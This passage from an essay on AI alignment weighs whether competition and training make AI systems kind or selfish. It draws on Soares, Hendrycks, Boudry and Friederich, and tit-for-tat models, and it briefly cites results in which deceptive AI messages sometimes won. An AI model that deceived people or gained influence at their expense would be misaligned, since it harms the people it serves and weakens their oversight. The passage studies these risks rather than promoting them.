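Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022) against the view that AI systems that learn among other agents can be expected to be kind because people evolved under competition and are often kind. He extends this argument to training that designers intend to produce friendliness. Kindness was useful to human ancestors, he argues, but an agent could get the same benefits in many other ways. The form kindness took in people depended on details of their environment, genes and brains, and those details would probably differ in another learning process.

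The models of evolution in earlier sections support part of this argument. Tit-for-tat sustains cooperation without giving any weight to anyone else's payoff, so cooperative behaviour is weak evidence of concern for others. A commenter in the discussion *The curious case of pretty good human inner outer alignment* similarly traces human niceness to repeated interaction and to ancestors who mostly met others with similar strategies, and doubts that either condition would hold between people and very powerful AI systems.

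One reply under *Niceness is unnatural* is that designers who understood the drives behind human kindness could adapt them for an AI system, without copying them exactly or reproducing human evolution. In a modest example, Hughes and colleagues took guilt and envy from a model of human behaviour and obtained different kinds of cooperation by adjusting the strength of each. But Soares's objection still matters, because Tennant and colleagues' utilitarian model, which was rewarded for joint welfare, learned a fixed habit that failed when the game changed.

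Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, warns in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition between companies and governments may favor AI systems that gain influence at other people's expense. Companies and governments may copy and deploy these systems most widely, even if some developers build cooperative ones. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument and calls a trait selfish if it helps a system gain influence this way, whatever the system's motives. A system could be selfish in this sense and still cooperate perfectly with other AI systems.

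Hendrycks's critics answer that people, unlike nature, can choose what to select for. Breeders have made animals tamer by deciding which of them reproduce. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich use this comparison to argue that even a competitive market need not favour selfish AI systems if the people choosing between them want docile ones. They accept that systems that reproduced without human supervision could become dangerous.

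Hendrycks also recommends designing AI systems' motivations carefully, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether competition will leave developers free to select for cooperation. El and Zou's results support Hendrycks on this point. The audience in their study wanted good products and informative posts, but it could judge only the messages, and deceptive ones sometimes won.

Even without competition, selecting the agents that cooperate most often favors unconditional cooperators over tit-for-tat players if agents sometimes make mistakes. Tit-for-tat players cooperate less because they answer every accidental defection with another. A designer who wants cooperation that can withstand defectors therefore has to include defectors in the tests and reward agents for refusing to cooperate with them.
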